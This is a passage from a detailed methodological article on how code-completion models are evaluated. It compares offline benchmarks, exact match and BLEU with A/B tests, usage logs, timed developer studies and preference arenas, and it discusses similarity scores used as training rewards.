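None of these correlations remained statistically significant after the teams corrected for the number they had tested. They needed the correction because they published 32 correlations, and at the usual 5% threshold one or two of those would look significant by chance. But small samples make it hard for a correlation to remain significant after correction. Each one used only 8 to 10 experiments, and with ten, a single rank correlation would have to be nearly 0.9 to remain significant on its own.

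### What so few experiments can show

The offline scores could still have been useful despite the lack of significant results. If the true correlation between a benchmark and users' responses were 0.5, ten experiments would detect it only about 30% of the time, even without the correction. The 95% intervals around the published values are also wide, running from −0.95 to −0.09 for the −0.71 in the table and from −0.92 to 0.34 for the −0.45.

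The candidates were also a selected group. The teams tested many saved versions of each model offline and sent only the promising ones to A/B tests. They also left out four candidates whose experiments they had stopped early, mostly because the results were clearly bad. Because these steps removed poor models, the analysis can't show how well a benchmark identifies them.

Selection can greatly reduce a correlation. Suppose an offline score had a correlation of 0.7 with users' responses across all the saved versions, and the teams tested only the top tenth by that score. If both measures follow a bell curve, the correlation within that top tenth would be only about 0.37. The teams used several benchmarks and their own judgment, so this calculation doesn't apply exactly, but their selection would also lower the correlation.

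The measurements of developers' responses are also imprecise. In the experiment with the final Phase 1 candidate, accepted suggestions fell by 2.6%, with a margin of error of 9.4 percentage points. If the true differences between candidates are only a few per cent, much of the variation in the online results is noise that no benchmark could predict. The experiments also ran at different times, and some used different versions of the editor software.

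The results show that, among models already good enough for an A/B test, these teams couldn't rely on an offline score to choose the one users would prefer. The teams didn't include exact match or BLEU, which might do better or worse. Other researchers could follow up on the correlations, for example by testing whether a judge that knows how developers responded to earlier suggestions can predict dismissals.

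One experiment shows why a good benchmark score may not predict whether users accept a model's suggestions. The final Phase 1 model passed the tests on 92% of the single-line gaps in Augmented HumanEval. But when the teams removed the separate completion model and used this model alone, users accepted 22% fewer suggestions. Every benchmark item has a gap to fill, whereas in the editor the model also has to choose between completing the current line, editing another line and suggesting nothing. The teams suspected that some of its completions were also too short to be useful.

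### The same model in a different editor

Users' responses also depend on the software that displays the suggestions. In an early version of Microsoft's new system, a completion the user had ignored could stay available after the cursor moved and then reappear as a suggested edit. The teams changed the editor software to prevent this and ran an A/B test with the same model in both groups.

Users with the change dismissed 22.4% fewer suggestions. The number they accepted didn't change significantly, so the software had mostly removed unwanted repetitions. An offline benchmark that scores only the model's output would give the same result with or without the change, whether it used BLEU, exact match or unit tests.

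In another experiment, the teams tested a feature that shows the start of a long completion while the rest is still arriving. Turning it off reduced accepted suggestions by 10.2%, because 6.5% fewer suggestions appeared and users accepted about 4% fewer of those that did.

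## What do user studies measure, and how far can they settle the question?

The A/B tests at Facebook and Microsoft showed which version of a tool made suggestions that people accepted more, but not whether anyone finished their work sooner. Researchers have studied developers with several methods, which differ in what they can establish.

| Kind of study | What researchers record | What it can establish | Main weakness |
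|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of snippets | Programmers' opinions of code they have read | Which code looks correct or helpful | Nobody has to use the code |
| Usage logs | Acceptances, edits and deletions in ordinary work | What developers do with suggestions | Easy lines and keen users can make completions look good |
| A/B experiments | The same events, with versions of a tool assigned at random | Whether a change to the tool changed behaviour | The behaviour may not reflect any benefit |
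| Timed tasks | Time and correctness on set exercises | Whether the help made people faster on those exercises | The exercises are often short and unlike daily work |
| Field trials | Time or output on developers' own work | Whether a tool helps in real projects | Too coarse to judge single completions |

Dibia and colleagues collected ratings, ZTE's researchers analysed logs, and Microsoft's teams ran A/B experiments. None of these methods directly measures how much time a completion saves.

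### What the usage measures count

Time is hard to measure in ordinary work, because a developer who stops typing may be thinking, reading or talking to a colleague. Companies therefore count events the editor can log.

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Accepted completions divided by displayed completions | Short, safe suggestions raise it |
| Ratio of completed code | Characters from accepted completions divided by all characters written | Long suggestions and wordy code raise it |
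| Accepted characters | Characters in accepted completions, often per hour | It includes text that the developer deletes a moment later |
| Persistence rate | Accepted completions still unchanged after a set time, divided by all accepted completions | A fault that nobody has noticed counts as a success |
| Retained characters | Characters from accepted completions that are still in the code after a set time | One long block can outweigh many helpful lines |

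Any of these measures can look good while developers get slower. Suppose developers write the same 2,000 characters of code with each of three tools. They type 5 characters a second and keep everything they accept. Reading a suggestion takes 1 second for 6 characters, 2 seconds for 40, and 6 seconds for 120.

| Tool | Suggestions displayed | Characters in each | Acceptance rate | Accepted characters | Ratio of completed code | Time saved |
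|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and safe | 50 | 6 | 60% | 180 | 9% | −14 s |
| Selective | 20 | 40 | 50% | 400 | 20% | +40 s |
| Long | 50 | 120 | 20% | 1,200 | 60% | −60 s |

The short suggestions have the highest acceptance rate and the long ones contribute the most code, but only the selective tool saves time. Persistence is 100% for all three, so it doesn't distinguish them. The reading times are invented, and the calculation leaves out the thinking that a good long suggestion can save.

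A company can raise its acceptance rate without changing the model. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler et al., 2022) warns that a tool could cut each suggestion in half and offer the two halves in turn. Suppose developers used to accept 3 suggestions out of 10. If they now accept those 3 first halves, then see and accept the second halves, they accept 6 suggestions out of 13. The rate rises from 30% to 46%, although they get the same code.

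The acceptance rate also depends on who is working and when, even with the same tool. Ziegler and colleagues found that Copilot users in the United States accepted 21.2% of suggestions during working hours and 23.5% at weekends.

Persistence, or how much of an accepted completion remains over time, is a check on hasty acceptances. On average across users in this study, 64% of accepted completions were unchanged after 30 seconds and 46% after ten minutes. The researchers also counted completions as "mostly unchanged" if their edit distance from the original was below 33%, and 76% met that standard after ten minutes. Neither measure would catch the fault in `return items.size() != 0;`. The line counts as unchanged until the developer finds the fault, and as mostly unchanged afterwards, because the fix changes only one of its 25 characters. But a correct line stops counting as unchanged as soon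 as the developer renames a variable in it.

### Acceptance and felt productivity

Ziegler and colleagues wanted to know which usage measure best reflects how productive developers feel. They emailed 17,420 users of Copilot's free preview, analysed 2,631 survey responses, and matched 2,047 of them to four weeks of usage data. Respondents rated twelve statements, such as whether they completed tasks faster with Copilot, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged each person's ratings into one score and correlated it with each usage measure.

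| Usage measure | Correlation with felt productivity |
|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 0.24 |
| Completions unchanged after 30 seconds, divided by those displayed | 0.21 |
| Accepted completions per hour | 0.21 |
| Accepted characters per hour | 0.16 |
| Persistence rate after 30 seconds | 0.06 |
| Persistence rate after 10 minutes | 0.00 |

The researchers concluded that acceptance rate predicts how productive developers feel better than persistence does. They suggested that a template the developer can adapt may be as useful as a perfect but obvious line, which is also a reason to credit completions that are nearly right.

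However, much of the difference comes from the denominator. Dividing the number of surviving completions by the number displayed, instead of the number accepted, raises the correlation from 0.06 to 0.21, close to that of the acceptance rate. A developer who accepts one suggestion in a hundred and keeps it has a persistence rate of 100%, although the tool has hardly helped. The persistence rate probably had a low correlation because it ignores how often developers accept suggestions, so the result doesn't mean that the survival of accepted code is unimportant.

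Even the strongest correlation, 0.24, accounts for only about 6% of the variation in perceived productivity. It also compares developers rather than individual completions. Developers who like Copilot may both accept more suggestions and give higher ratings. If so, raising the acceptance rate wouldn't make anyone more productive. The researchers illustrate this with a faulty Tab key that accepts 80% of suggestions by accident. Only about 15% of the people they emailed responded, and the study had no comparison group working without Copilot. The survey therefore can't show that accepting completions saves time, or that a tool with a higher acceptance rate saves more of it.

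### Felt speed and measured speed

How productive developers feel is not a reliable substitute for measured time, because they can misjudge how much time they saved. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, found that even experienced developers could be wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each task.

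The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had saved them 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers recorded the time for each task themselves, so they misjudged how those times compared with how long the work would have taken without AI.

These developers mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and they could chat with the model or have it edit files on its own. The 19% is therefore not an estimate for code completion, and the tools are now old. The warning about surveys still applies to code completion, because developers can sincerely report saving time when they didn't.

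Researchers have struggled to measure the gap again with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025. In METR's raw figures (2026), AI reduced task times by 18% for developers who had returned from the first trial and by 4% for new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable because many developers refused to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without it. The true time saving is probably larger.

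In early 2026, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Nobody timed their work, so the survey can't show how far off that estimate is. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier mistake, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group.

### What researchers count as productivity

*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 papers on coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes. A typical paper used five. Even "task completion time" could mean a measured number of minutes, an estimated percentage, or agreement with a statement about working faster. Positive results were more common for developers' perceptions than for objective measurements.

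The wording of a question can hide a negative result. Wittig and colleagues point out that someone who disagrees that AI improves their productivity may think it has no effect or makes them less productive.

Many studies organise their measures with SPACE, a framework that divides productivity into satisfaction, performance, activity, communication and efficiency. Mohamed, Assi and Guizani (2026), in *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity*, reviewed 39 studies published up to 2024 and found that 90% covered at least two of the five dimensions but only 15% covered more than three. Two studies could therefore reach different but correct conclusions about whether a completion is useful, if one measured whether people enjoyed it and the other measured whether it saved time.

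Counting output has the same problem as counting accepted characters. Becker and colleagues cite field studies that found increases of 14% to 51% in lines of code, commits (saved sets of changes) or pull requests (changes submitted for review). AI can raise all three without helping developers get more done, since they may write wordier code or split the same work into smaller pieces.

Time saved in writing code can also be lost later. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms that had adopted AI at different times. Coding assistants and agents both increased coding productivity, but software output rose by less. With agents, a major reason was that code review took longer and more often ended in a request for changes. A study of completions should therefore measure the time until the code is good enough to keep, rather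 than stopping when the developer accepts the completion.

### Benchmark scores, preferences and time

In a timed task, everyone does the same work, so researchers can measure a difference in speed without relying on anyone's impression. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a complex task and estimated that three AI features together made them about 21% faster, with a wide confidence interval. The study compared work with and without AI, so it can't show which suggestions helped.

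Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, varied the quality of the help instead. They gave 243 people, 80% of them students, 35 minutes to solve as many short programming problems as they could. Each person worked through a subset of the 17 problems. Some people had no model, some had completions from one of three models, and some could chat with one of four. The models received the problem description only if the person typed it in, just as a real tool has no access to what a developer intends.

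| Model | Time per problem, compared with no model | Completions accepted | Rated helpfulness of completions, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, 7 billion parameters | 10 s longer | 9% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama, 34 billion parameters | 64 s shorter | 5% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 s shorter | 15% | 5.1 |

The times in the table combine people who had completions with people who had chat. Those without a model averaged 400 seconds per problem.

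People tended to save more time with models that had better benchmark scores, but not in proportion. In the chat groups, the larger CodeLlama scored 19% higher than the smaller one on HumanEval, and people who used it were 23% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than the larger CodeLlama, but people were only 8% faster with it. The 8% estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 11% slower to 25% faster, so the study doesn't rule out a larger benefit.

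People's preferences matched their task times less well. They accepted the fewest completions from the larger CodeLlama and rated them least helpful, although they worked faster with it than with the smaller one. Some complained that the larger model's suggestions had little to do with the code they had written. Both the gap between 5% and 9% acceptance and the 64-second difference in task time could be due to chance, so this evidence is tentative.

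Persistence matched task times somewhat better. Accepted suggestions from the larger CodeLlama and GPT-3.5 stayed in the code more often than those from the smaller model, and people also worked faster with the two larger models. This seems to contradict the Copilot survey, but Ziegler and colleagues compared people by how productive they felt, while Mozannar and colleagues compared models by how fast people worked. Three models are too few to establish which measure is better in general.

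The groups were also small, with about 25 to 35 people given each model. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each of two groups is:

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here δ is the difference to detect and σ is the standard deviation of people's times. The constants are set for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The average time in the study was 358 seconds, with a standard deviation of 153. If that standard deviation describes the variation between people, a study with two groups of 30 can reliably detect only differences of about 110 seconds (31%) or more. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 290 people per group.

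*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected preferences on a larger scale, from people doing their own work. Its editor extension showed two completions from different models, one above the other in random order. The developer pressed Tab for the upper one, pressed Shift+Tab for the lower one, or kept typing to ignore both. Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models.

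To turn the votes into a ranking, the researchers gave each model a strength, β, and estimated the strengths that best fit this formula:

$$P(\text{model } i \text{ beats model } j) = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i} + e^{\beta_j}}$$

A model whose strength is 0.2 higher than another's should win about 55% of their contests. The researchers compared this ranking with five others. Its rank correlation was 0.62 with people's votes on coding answers in a chat service, but only between −0.15 and 0.10 with three benchmarks. None of those benchmarks includes tasks that involve filling gaps in existing code. They also mostly resemble coding exercises, while Copilot Arena's users did work ranging from web pages to data processing.

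These low correlations are weak evidence that benchmarks are useless. With ten models, a rank correlation of 0.10 has a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 0.7. All ten were also strong models for their time, which makes them harder to rank.

Unlike ordinary logs, Copilot Arena shows the same developer two models' completions at the same point in the code, so a hard line or a generous user can't favour one model. But a vote shows only which completion the developer preferred, and both may have taken more time than they saved. The tool also collected only about one vote for every 390 suggestions, so the ranking reflects the small share of cases in which someone wanted one of the two.

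### An experiment on completions that fail exact match

RealHumanEval and Copilot Arena compare whole models, and every model produces both good and bad completions. Researchers would have to vary only the kind of completion to find out how useful a completion is when exact match scores it 0.

They could take a well-tested project, remove 60 lines, and ask developers to fill the gaps in order. For each gap, they would store one completion of each kind in advance, from real models where possible, since invented errors may be easier to spot. For the Java line, the stored completions might be these:

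| Kind | Example | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | `return items.size() == 0;` | 1 |
| Equivalent | `return items.isEmpty();` | 0 |
| Nearly right | `return items.size() != 0;` | 0 |
| Wrong | `return items.get(0).equals(item);` | 0 |

Two people would label the completions before the experiment, using unit tests and differential testing. "Nearly right" needs a fixed definition, such as at most three token edits from a correct line. That line doesn't have to be the reference, because a small mistake in an `isEmpty()` version is just as easy to repair. The researchers should also record whether the editor would flag the fault.

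Whenever a developer reached a gap, the computer would randomly choose one of the four completions or no completion. Without random assignment, the difficulty of the line would distort the results. Suppose completions have no effect on speed, easy lines take 5 seconds and hard lines take 20. A model produces an equivalent completion for 80% of easy lines and 20% of hard ones, and a wrong completion for the rest. If easy and hard lines are equally common, developers will average 8 seconds on lines with an equivalent completion and 17 on lines with a wrong one. Someone comparing these averages in a log could wrongly conclude that equivalent completions save 9 seconds.

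Researchers should group developers by the kind of completion they saw and compare the whole groups, including those who rejected the completion. Developers choose what to accept, so those who accept a faulty line may be more hurried or less experienced than those who reject it.

The main outcome would be how long a developer takes, after reaching the gap, to get a line that passes hidden tests and that a reviewer would accept. This would include any time spent coming back later to fix the line. The researchers would also count the faults left at the end and any later edits to the line.

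Because each developer fills many gaps, this experiment needs fewer people than a comparison of whole tasks. The number of developers, J, needed to compare one kind of completion with no completion is roughly:

$$J = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(\tau^2 + 2\sigma^2/m)}{\delta^2}$$

Here m is the number of gaps of each kind per developer, which is 12 if 60 gaps are divided evenly among five conditions. The calculation also needs three assumptions:

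- The smallest difference worth detecting, δ, is 1 second per line.
- After allowing for the difficulty of each gap, one developer's times vary with a standard deviation, σ, of 8 seconds.
- The benefit differs between developers with a standard deviation, τ, of 2 seconds.

The study would need about 115 developers, or about 154 after correcting for three comparisons, one for each kind of completion that fails exact match. The second assumption matters most. If σ is 16 seconds, even a single comparison needs about 366 developers. A small pilot could estimate σ before the researchers choose a sample size.

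Faults are harder to study because they are rare. If developers leave a fault in 2% of gaps without a completion and in 4% of gaps with a nearly right completion, detecting the difference takes about 1,140 gaps of each kind. A group of 115 developers would provide 1,380, which is enough if developers don't differ much in how many faults they miss.

But the uncertainty about faults would still be large when converted into time. If each missed fault adds five minutes of work later, as in the earlier example, two extra faults per hundred lines add 6 seconds per line. The experiment would measure the time saved immediately to within about 0.7 seconds, but the time lost later only to within about 4 seconds. It could therefore give a fairly precise answer for equivalent completions, if developers rarely introduce faults when they use them, and a much rougher one for completions with hidden errors.

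Existing studies have used parts of this design. Vasconcelos and colleagues timed people repairing faulty functions, and *To Tab or Not to Tab* planted wrong lines among a tool's suggestions. In RealHumanEval, Mozannar and colleagues randomly varied the maximum length of each completion, which changed one property of the suggestions independently of the code around them. None of these studies compared equivalent, nearly right and wrong completions for the same gaps.

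The design also avoids the problem that spoiled METR's second trial, since nobody has to give up AI for a whole task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot with a similar advantage, which randomly assigned people one of two AI models for the same eight-hour task. Those with the newer model reached the other group's final result in about 4.4 hours. The task was research, and the help was far more capable than code completion, but the pilot shows that an experiment can vary the quality of the help without taking it away.

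The experiment would still differ from daily work in two ways. Developers who see many wrong completions may start to distrust all of them, so the mix of right and wrong completions should resemble a real tool's, or the researchers should vary it between developers. The developers would also be filling gaps in someone else's code. In their own code, they often know the next line before the completion appears, so they can check a completion that matches it more quickly and are more distracted by one that doesn't.

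A company could run a version of this study in its own editor by withholding a random share of completions and timing how long developers take with and without them. It would have to label each completion without using the code the developer finally wrote, because a displayed suggestion can change that code. Its labels would also be less reliable, because it would have fewer suitable tests than the prepared project.

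## When is it still reasonable to report exact match?

Most researchers who build a new completion method can't recruit 115 developers to try it, but they can compute exact match on thousands of stored items almost for free. Exact match is a reasonable way to compare two versions of the same system on short completions. It is less reliable for comparing models from different families, and even riskier as a training target.

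### How common surface scores are

*Evaluating Code Recommender Systems* (Borst and Sobernig, 2026) reviews 92 studies from 2017 to 2024 whose main purpose was to evaluate tools that recommend code. The studies used 393 different metrics, only 53 of which appeared in more than one study. BLEU was the most common with 15 uses, followed by pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts passes the tests) with 11. Task completion time had 9 uses and acceptance rate had 6.

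Borst and Sobernig list 13 metrics that appear in more than four studies, and exact match isn't among them. This may be because they excluded papers that mainly propose a new tool from this count, and because only 18.5% of the tool uses they recorded were completion. They call the popularity of BLEU and similar scores surprising, given the evidence against these scores, and recommend tests instead. In a wider set of 405 papers, 70% of the evaluations were offline and involved no people, 11% were user studies, and under 2% were online.

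Papers that propose completion methods still reported exact match as a main result in 2026. In *Better Call Grep* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues have a language model write text-search commands to find relevant code elsewhere in the project. Their main result is an exact-match score 7% to 16% higher than the best earlier method's. These gains are relative, so a 7% gain on a score of 40% is 2.8 percentage points. Lu and colleagues also lead with exact match, reporting an average gain of 8.9% for their combination of a small and a large model.

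### Researchers' reasons for using exact match

One reason to report exact match is to make results comparable with earlier work. Many completion tools split a project's files into chunks, then search them for relevant code to add to the model's prompt. In *How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?*, Wu, Jahangirova and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of chunking files, with different models, search methods and settings. They chose exact match because both of their benchmarks and all the earlier systems they cite use it.

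Even when two papers report the same metric, their scores may not be fully comparable. Wu and colleagues could use only 1,937 of the 2,665 Python items in CrossCodeEval because some projects were no longer public. Wang and colleagues list all 2,665. A difference between the two papers' scores could therefore come partly from the missing items.

The time it takes to run tests is a stronger reason to report exact match. The chunking study covered 864 combinations and about 2.4 million completions. If testing each completion took a minute, the tests would take one computer about four and a half years. Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* that building and testing a large project can take minutes or hours. Their items also lack much of the surrounding project, so many of them can't be compiled.

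*Green AI* gives a similar reason for using surface scores on lines from large projects, although it uses tests for a second benchmark of small, self-contained programs. Comparing text also works in any programming language. The chunking researchers repeated their Python experiment in Java with the same set-up, and the same method came last in both languages.

Some researchers also argue that a completion inside a project should match the reference because the project largely determines the right names. *Green AI* expects a model that can see the project's other files to follow its naming conventions. Dai and colleagues make the stronger argument that a developer completing a line has to refer to things that already exist in the project, so a different name usually refers to the wrong object or breaks the code.

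This is a good argument about variables. If the developer's list is called `items`, a completion that uses `orders` is almost certainly wrong. The argument is weaker for operations, because a project often contains more than one suitable name, as with `size` and `isEmpty`. It also doesn't cover differences that don't involve names, such as extra brackets or reversed operands.

### Do missed equivalents cancel out?

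Even if exact match misses completions that are equivalent to the reference, it could still rank systems correctly as long as it misses them equally often for each system. Suppose system X matches the reference on 50% of items and system Y on 48%. The table shows their scores with the equivalent completions added back under two assumptions.

| Assumption | X | Y | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
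| Exact match only | 50% | 48% | X, by 2 points |
| 8% of each system's failures are equivalent | 54.0% | 52.2% | X, by 1.8 points |
| 4% of X's failures and 12% of Y's are equivalent | 52.0% | 54.2% | Y, by 2.2 points |

If the same share of X's and Y's exact-match failures are equivalent to the reference, these missed equivalents nearly cancel and X stays ahead. But if 4% of X's failures are equivalent and more than 7.7% of Y's are, Y overtakes X.

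The same condition can be stated with c, the share of completions that behave like the reference, and v, the share of those that are worded differently:

$$EM = c\,(1 - v)$$

If v is the same for both systems, exact match always ranks them in the right order. In the last row of the table, v is about 4% for X and 12% for Y.

The chunking study is close to the ideal case because the same models generated the completions for every method. Cutting files at function boundaries gave an exact-match score of 51.3% on single lines, compared with 56.9% for overlapping fixed-size windows. If 5% of the completions that failed exact match with windows were equivalent to the reference, 16% of those that failed with function boundaries would have to be equivalent for the two methods to tie. A difference that large is unlikely for the same models on the same lines, so the ranking is probably right.

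Smaller gaps in exact match are less reliable. On calls to the project's own functions, the windows scored 46.2%, while a method that kept only class and function declarations scored 45.9%. The two would tie if 5% of the windows' non-matching completions and 5.7% of the other method's were equivalent to the original code. The difference in scores was also statistically significant, but a significance test doesn't show whether exact match rejects more correct completions from one method than from the other.

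Wu and colleagues acknowledge that exact match may be particularly unfair to function chunking. The reason may be that this method gives the model less of the project's code, and so fewer examples of how its developers usually write code. The researchers checked their ranking with edit similarity and with the share of the reference that each completion matched before the first difference. Both gave the same ranking, so the result doesn't depend on an all-or-nothing score. But, like exact match, both compare the completion with the reference text, so they would also penalise `return items.isEmpty();`.

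### Where the systems' styles differ

The rates are more likely to differ between models that learned from different code. Wu and colleagues tested models on CrossCodeEval with only the current file in the prompt. DeepSeek-Coder (2023) matched 10.4% of the references, while Qwen3.5-9B (2026) matched 2.4%. On RepoEval, with code from other files in the prompt, Qwen3.5-9B scored higher than DeepSeek-Coder with every chunking method. The researchers were concerned that Qwen3.5-9B and two other models were unfamiliar with the style of completion CrossCodeEval expects, and left all three out of their main tests on it. DeepSeek-Coder may also have seen some of the answers in training.

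Training on code from the benchmark's own source creates a similar problem. Dai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 32,000 items from the RepoBench datasets and tested it on other RepoBench items. It matched 42.5% of the Java references, while a 32-billion-parameter model without this training matched 35.1%. The smaller model probably learned to use the project's code better, but it also had more practice with the expected form of the answer, and exact match can't show how much each contributed to its score.

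Small differences in style affect exact match scores more on longer completions. Suppose two systems are each right on 60% of items, but one rewords 2% of its correct lines and the other 4%. On single lines, they would score 58.8% and 57.6% on exact match. On ten-line completions, if each line is reworded independently, they would score 49% and 40%, a nine-point gap due entirely to style.

The metric's errors also don't cancel when researchers compare languages, because the items are different. In *Green AI*, the median edit similarity across models was 56 for Java and 43 for Python, but a separate benchmark with tests showed no significant difference between the two languages. *Green AI* suggests that Java's stricter structure may explain its higher similarity. This is only plausible, because the two benchmarks contain different tasks, but the similarity scores alone would have made the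 models look much better at Java.

### Surface scores as training rewards

A flawed score does more damage when it is used to train a model, because the model can learn the flaw. In reinforcement learning, the score is called a reward, and training makes completions with a high reward more likely. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) explains that rewards for code completion are often based on comparison with reference code, because code fragments are hard to run. One system it describes trains a second model to predict BLEU and edit similarity, so that the completion model gets feedback on each token instead of only at the end.

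Dai and colleagues combine edit similarity with the overlap between the identifiers in the completion and those in the reference. Apart from small bonuses for the right format and for writing exactly one line, their reward is:

$$\text{reward} = (1 + \text{identifier overlap}) \times \text{edit similarity}$$

The identifiers in the Java line `return items.size() == 0;` are `items` and `size`. Completion A replaces `size` with `isEmpty`, so its overlap is only 0.5, while B and C contain both identifiers.

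| Completion | Identifier overlap | Edit similarity (characters) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: `return items.isEmpty();` | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| B: `return items.size() != 0;` | 1 | 0.96 | 1.92 |
| C: `return items.size()` | 1 | 0.76 | 1.52 |

The training method generates several completions for the same gap and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If the group contained only these three, the average would be 1.45, so training would make the equivalent completion less likely and the one with the opposite meaning more likely. With exact match as the reward, all three would get 0 and the model would learn nothing from them, which is why the researchers wanted a score that gives partial credit.

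They also found that models often wrote far more than one line. When the first line was right, the reward also reinforced the unneeded lines after it, a problem the researchers call "reward leakage". The bonus for writing exactly one line was meant to prevent this.

Their method raised exact match on Python from 20.0% to 35.9% for one model, and a simpler version with exact match as the reward reached 35.1%. Both gains are large, but the researchers measured them only with exact match and other comparisons to the reference. Some of the improvement could therefore come from imitating the usual wording more closely, as happened when further training raised DiffuCoder's exact match much more than its pass rate.

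In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how a similarity reward affects correctness. They trained each of four models with different rewards and tested the trained models on five benchmarks with unit tests, which gave 20 comparisons with the untrained models for each reward.

| Reward | Pass rate rose | No change | Pass rate fell |
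|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to a reference solution | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Passing unit tests | 12 | 1 | 7 |
| Static checking | 15 | 0 | 5 |

The similarity reward helped about as often as it hurt. In the worst case, DiffuCoder's pass rate on one benchmark fell from 13.4% to 7.1%. Many of the other changes amounted to only a few problems, and two pairs of benchmarks use the same problems with different tests, so the counts of gains and losses are rough. The models also wrote whole programs from descriptions, which leaves more room for rewording than completing a single line does.

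Running tests wasn't always the best reward either, and it roughly doubled the training time for two of the four models. This supports the argument that running tests takes a lot of compute, but static checking is an alternative that takes little compute and doesn't depend on the wording of a reference.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found a similar weakness when training a model to repair code. Rewarding the model for textual similarity to the reference repair worked less well than rewarding it for similarity in meaning, as judged by a language model. Textual similarity was an unreliable reward below 0.5, and setting those rewards to 0 improved the results. A cut-off like this wouldn't help with B, whose similarity is 0.96.

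### Checks that make a score more informative

Researchers should first state exactly how they compute a score, because different formulas can share a name. Zhu and colleagues define edit similarity as twice the length of the longest common subsequence (the longest series of characters that two texts share in the same order), divided by the combined length of the texts. A scores 0.71 under that formula instead of 0.60. Borst and Sobernig cite work that found up to six variants of BLEU, each giving a different score for the same data.

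Exact match results are easy to break down by target length. Targets in the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues use average between 14 and 18 tokens, but an average can combine single brackets with complex calls. Separate scores for targets of one to four tokens, longer single lines, and multiple lines would show whether an improvement comes from code that takes effort to write, and how much of it comes from long targets, where exact match rejects more working code.

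Two people should also judge a random sample of each system's mismatches without knowing which system wrote them. The second person should judge every case, including those the first rejects. In the example with X and Y, suppose they read 200 mismatches from each system and find 8 equivalent completions from X and 24 from Y.

| System | Equivalent | 95% interval | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
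| X | 8 of 200 (4%) | 2.0–7.7% | 51.0–53.8% |
| Y | 24 of 200 (12%) | 8.2–17.2% | 52.3–57.0% |

This shows that exact match treats the two systems differently, but not that Y is better, because Y's corrected lead of 2.2 points has a margin of error of about 2.7 points. Reading 400 mismatches from each system would reduce the margin to about 1.9 points, not counting the uncertainty from the choice of benchmark items.

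If some of the projects have tests, researchers can run those tests on the same completions they score with exact match. Even a few hundred items would give an estimate of how much of each system's working code exact match marks as wrong. To exclude lines that no test checks, researchers should first replace each target with a deliberately wrong line and keep only the items where a test then fails.

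Finally, a significance test should compare the systems item by item. Suppose X leads Y by 2 points on 1,000 items. If X alone is right on 40 items and Y alone on 20, a difference that large would occur by chance about 1% of the time between equally good systems. If the counts are 110 and 90, it would occur about 16% of the time. The lead is the same in both cases, so a paper should also report how many items each system alone gets right.

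The number of projects also matters. The updated version of RepoEval that Wang and colleagues use has 4,000 items per language, but they come from only ten projects. Lines from the same project share names and coding style, so a system that does well on two or three of the projects could gain a lead that wouldn't hold on others. Resampling whole projects instead of single lines would show how much the result depends on which ten projects are in the benchmark.
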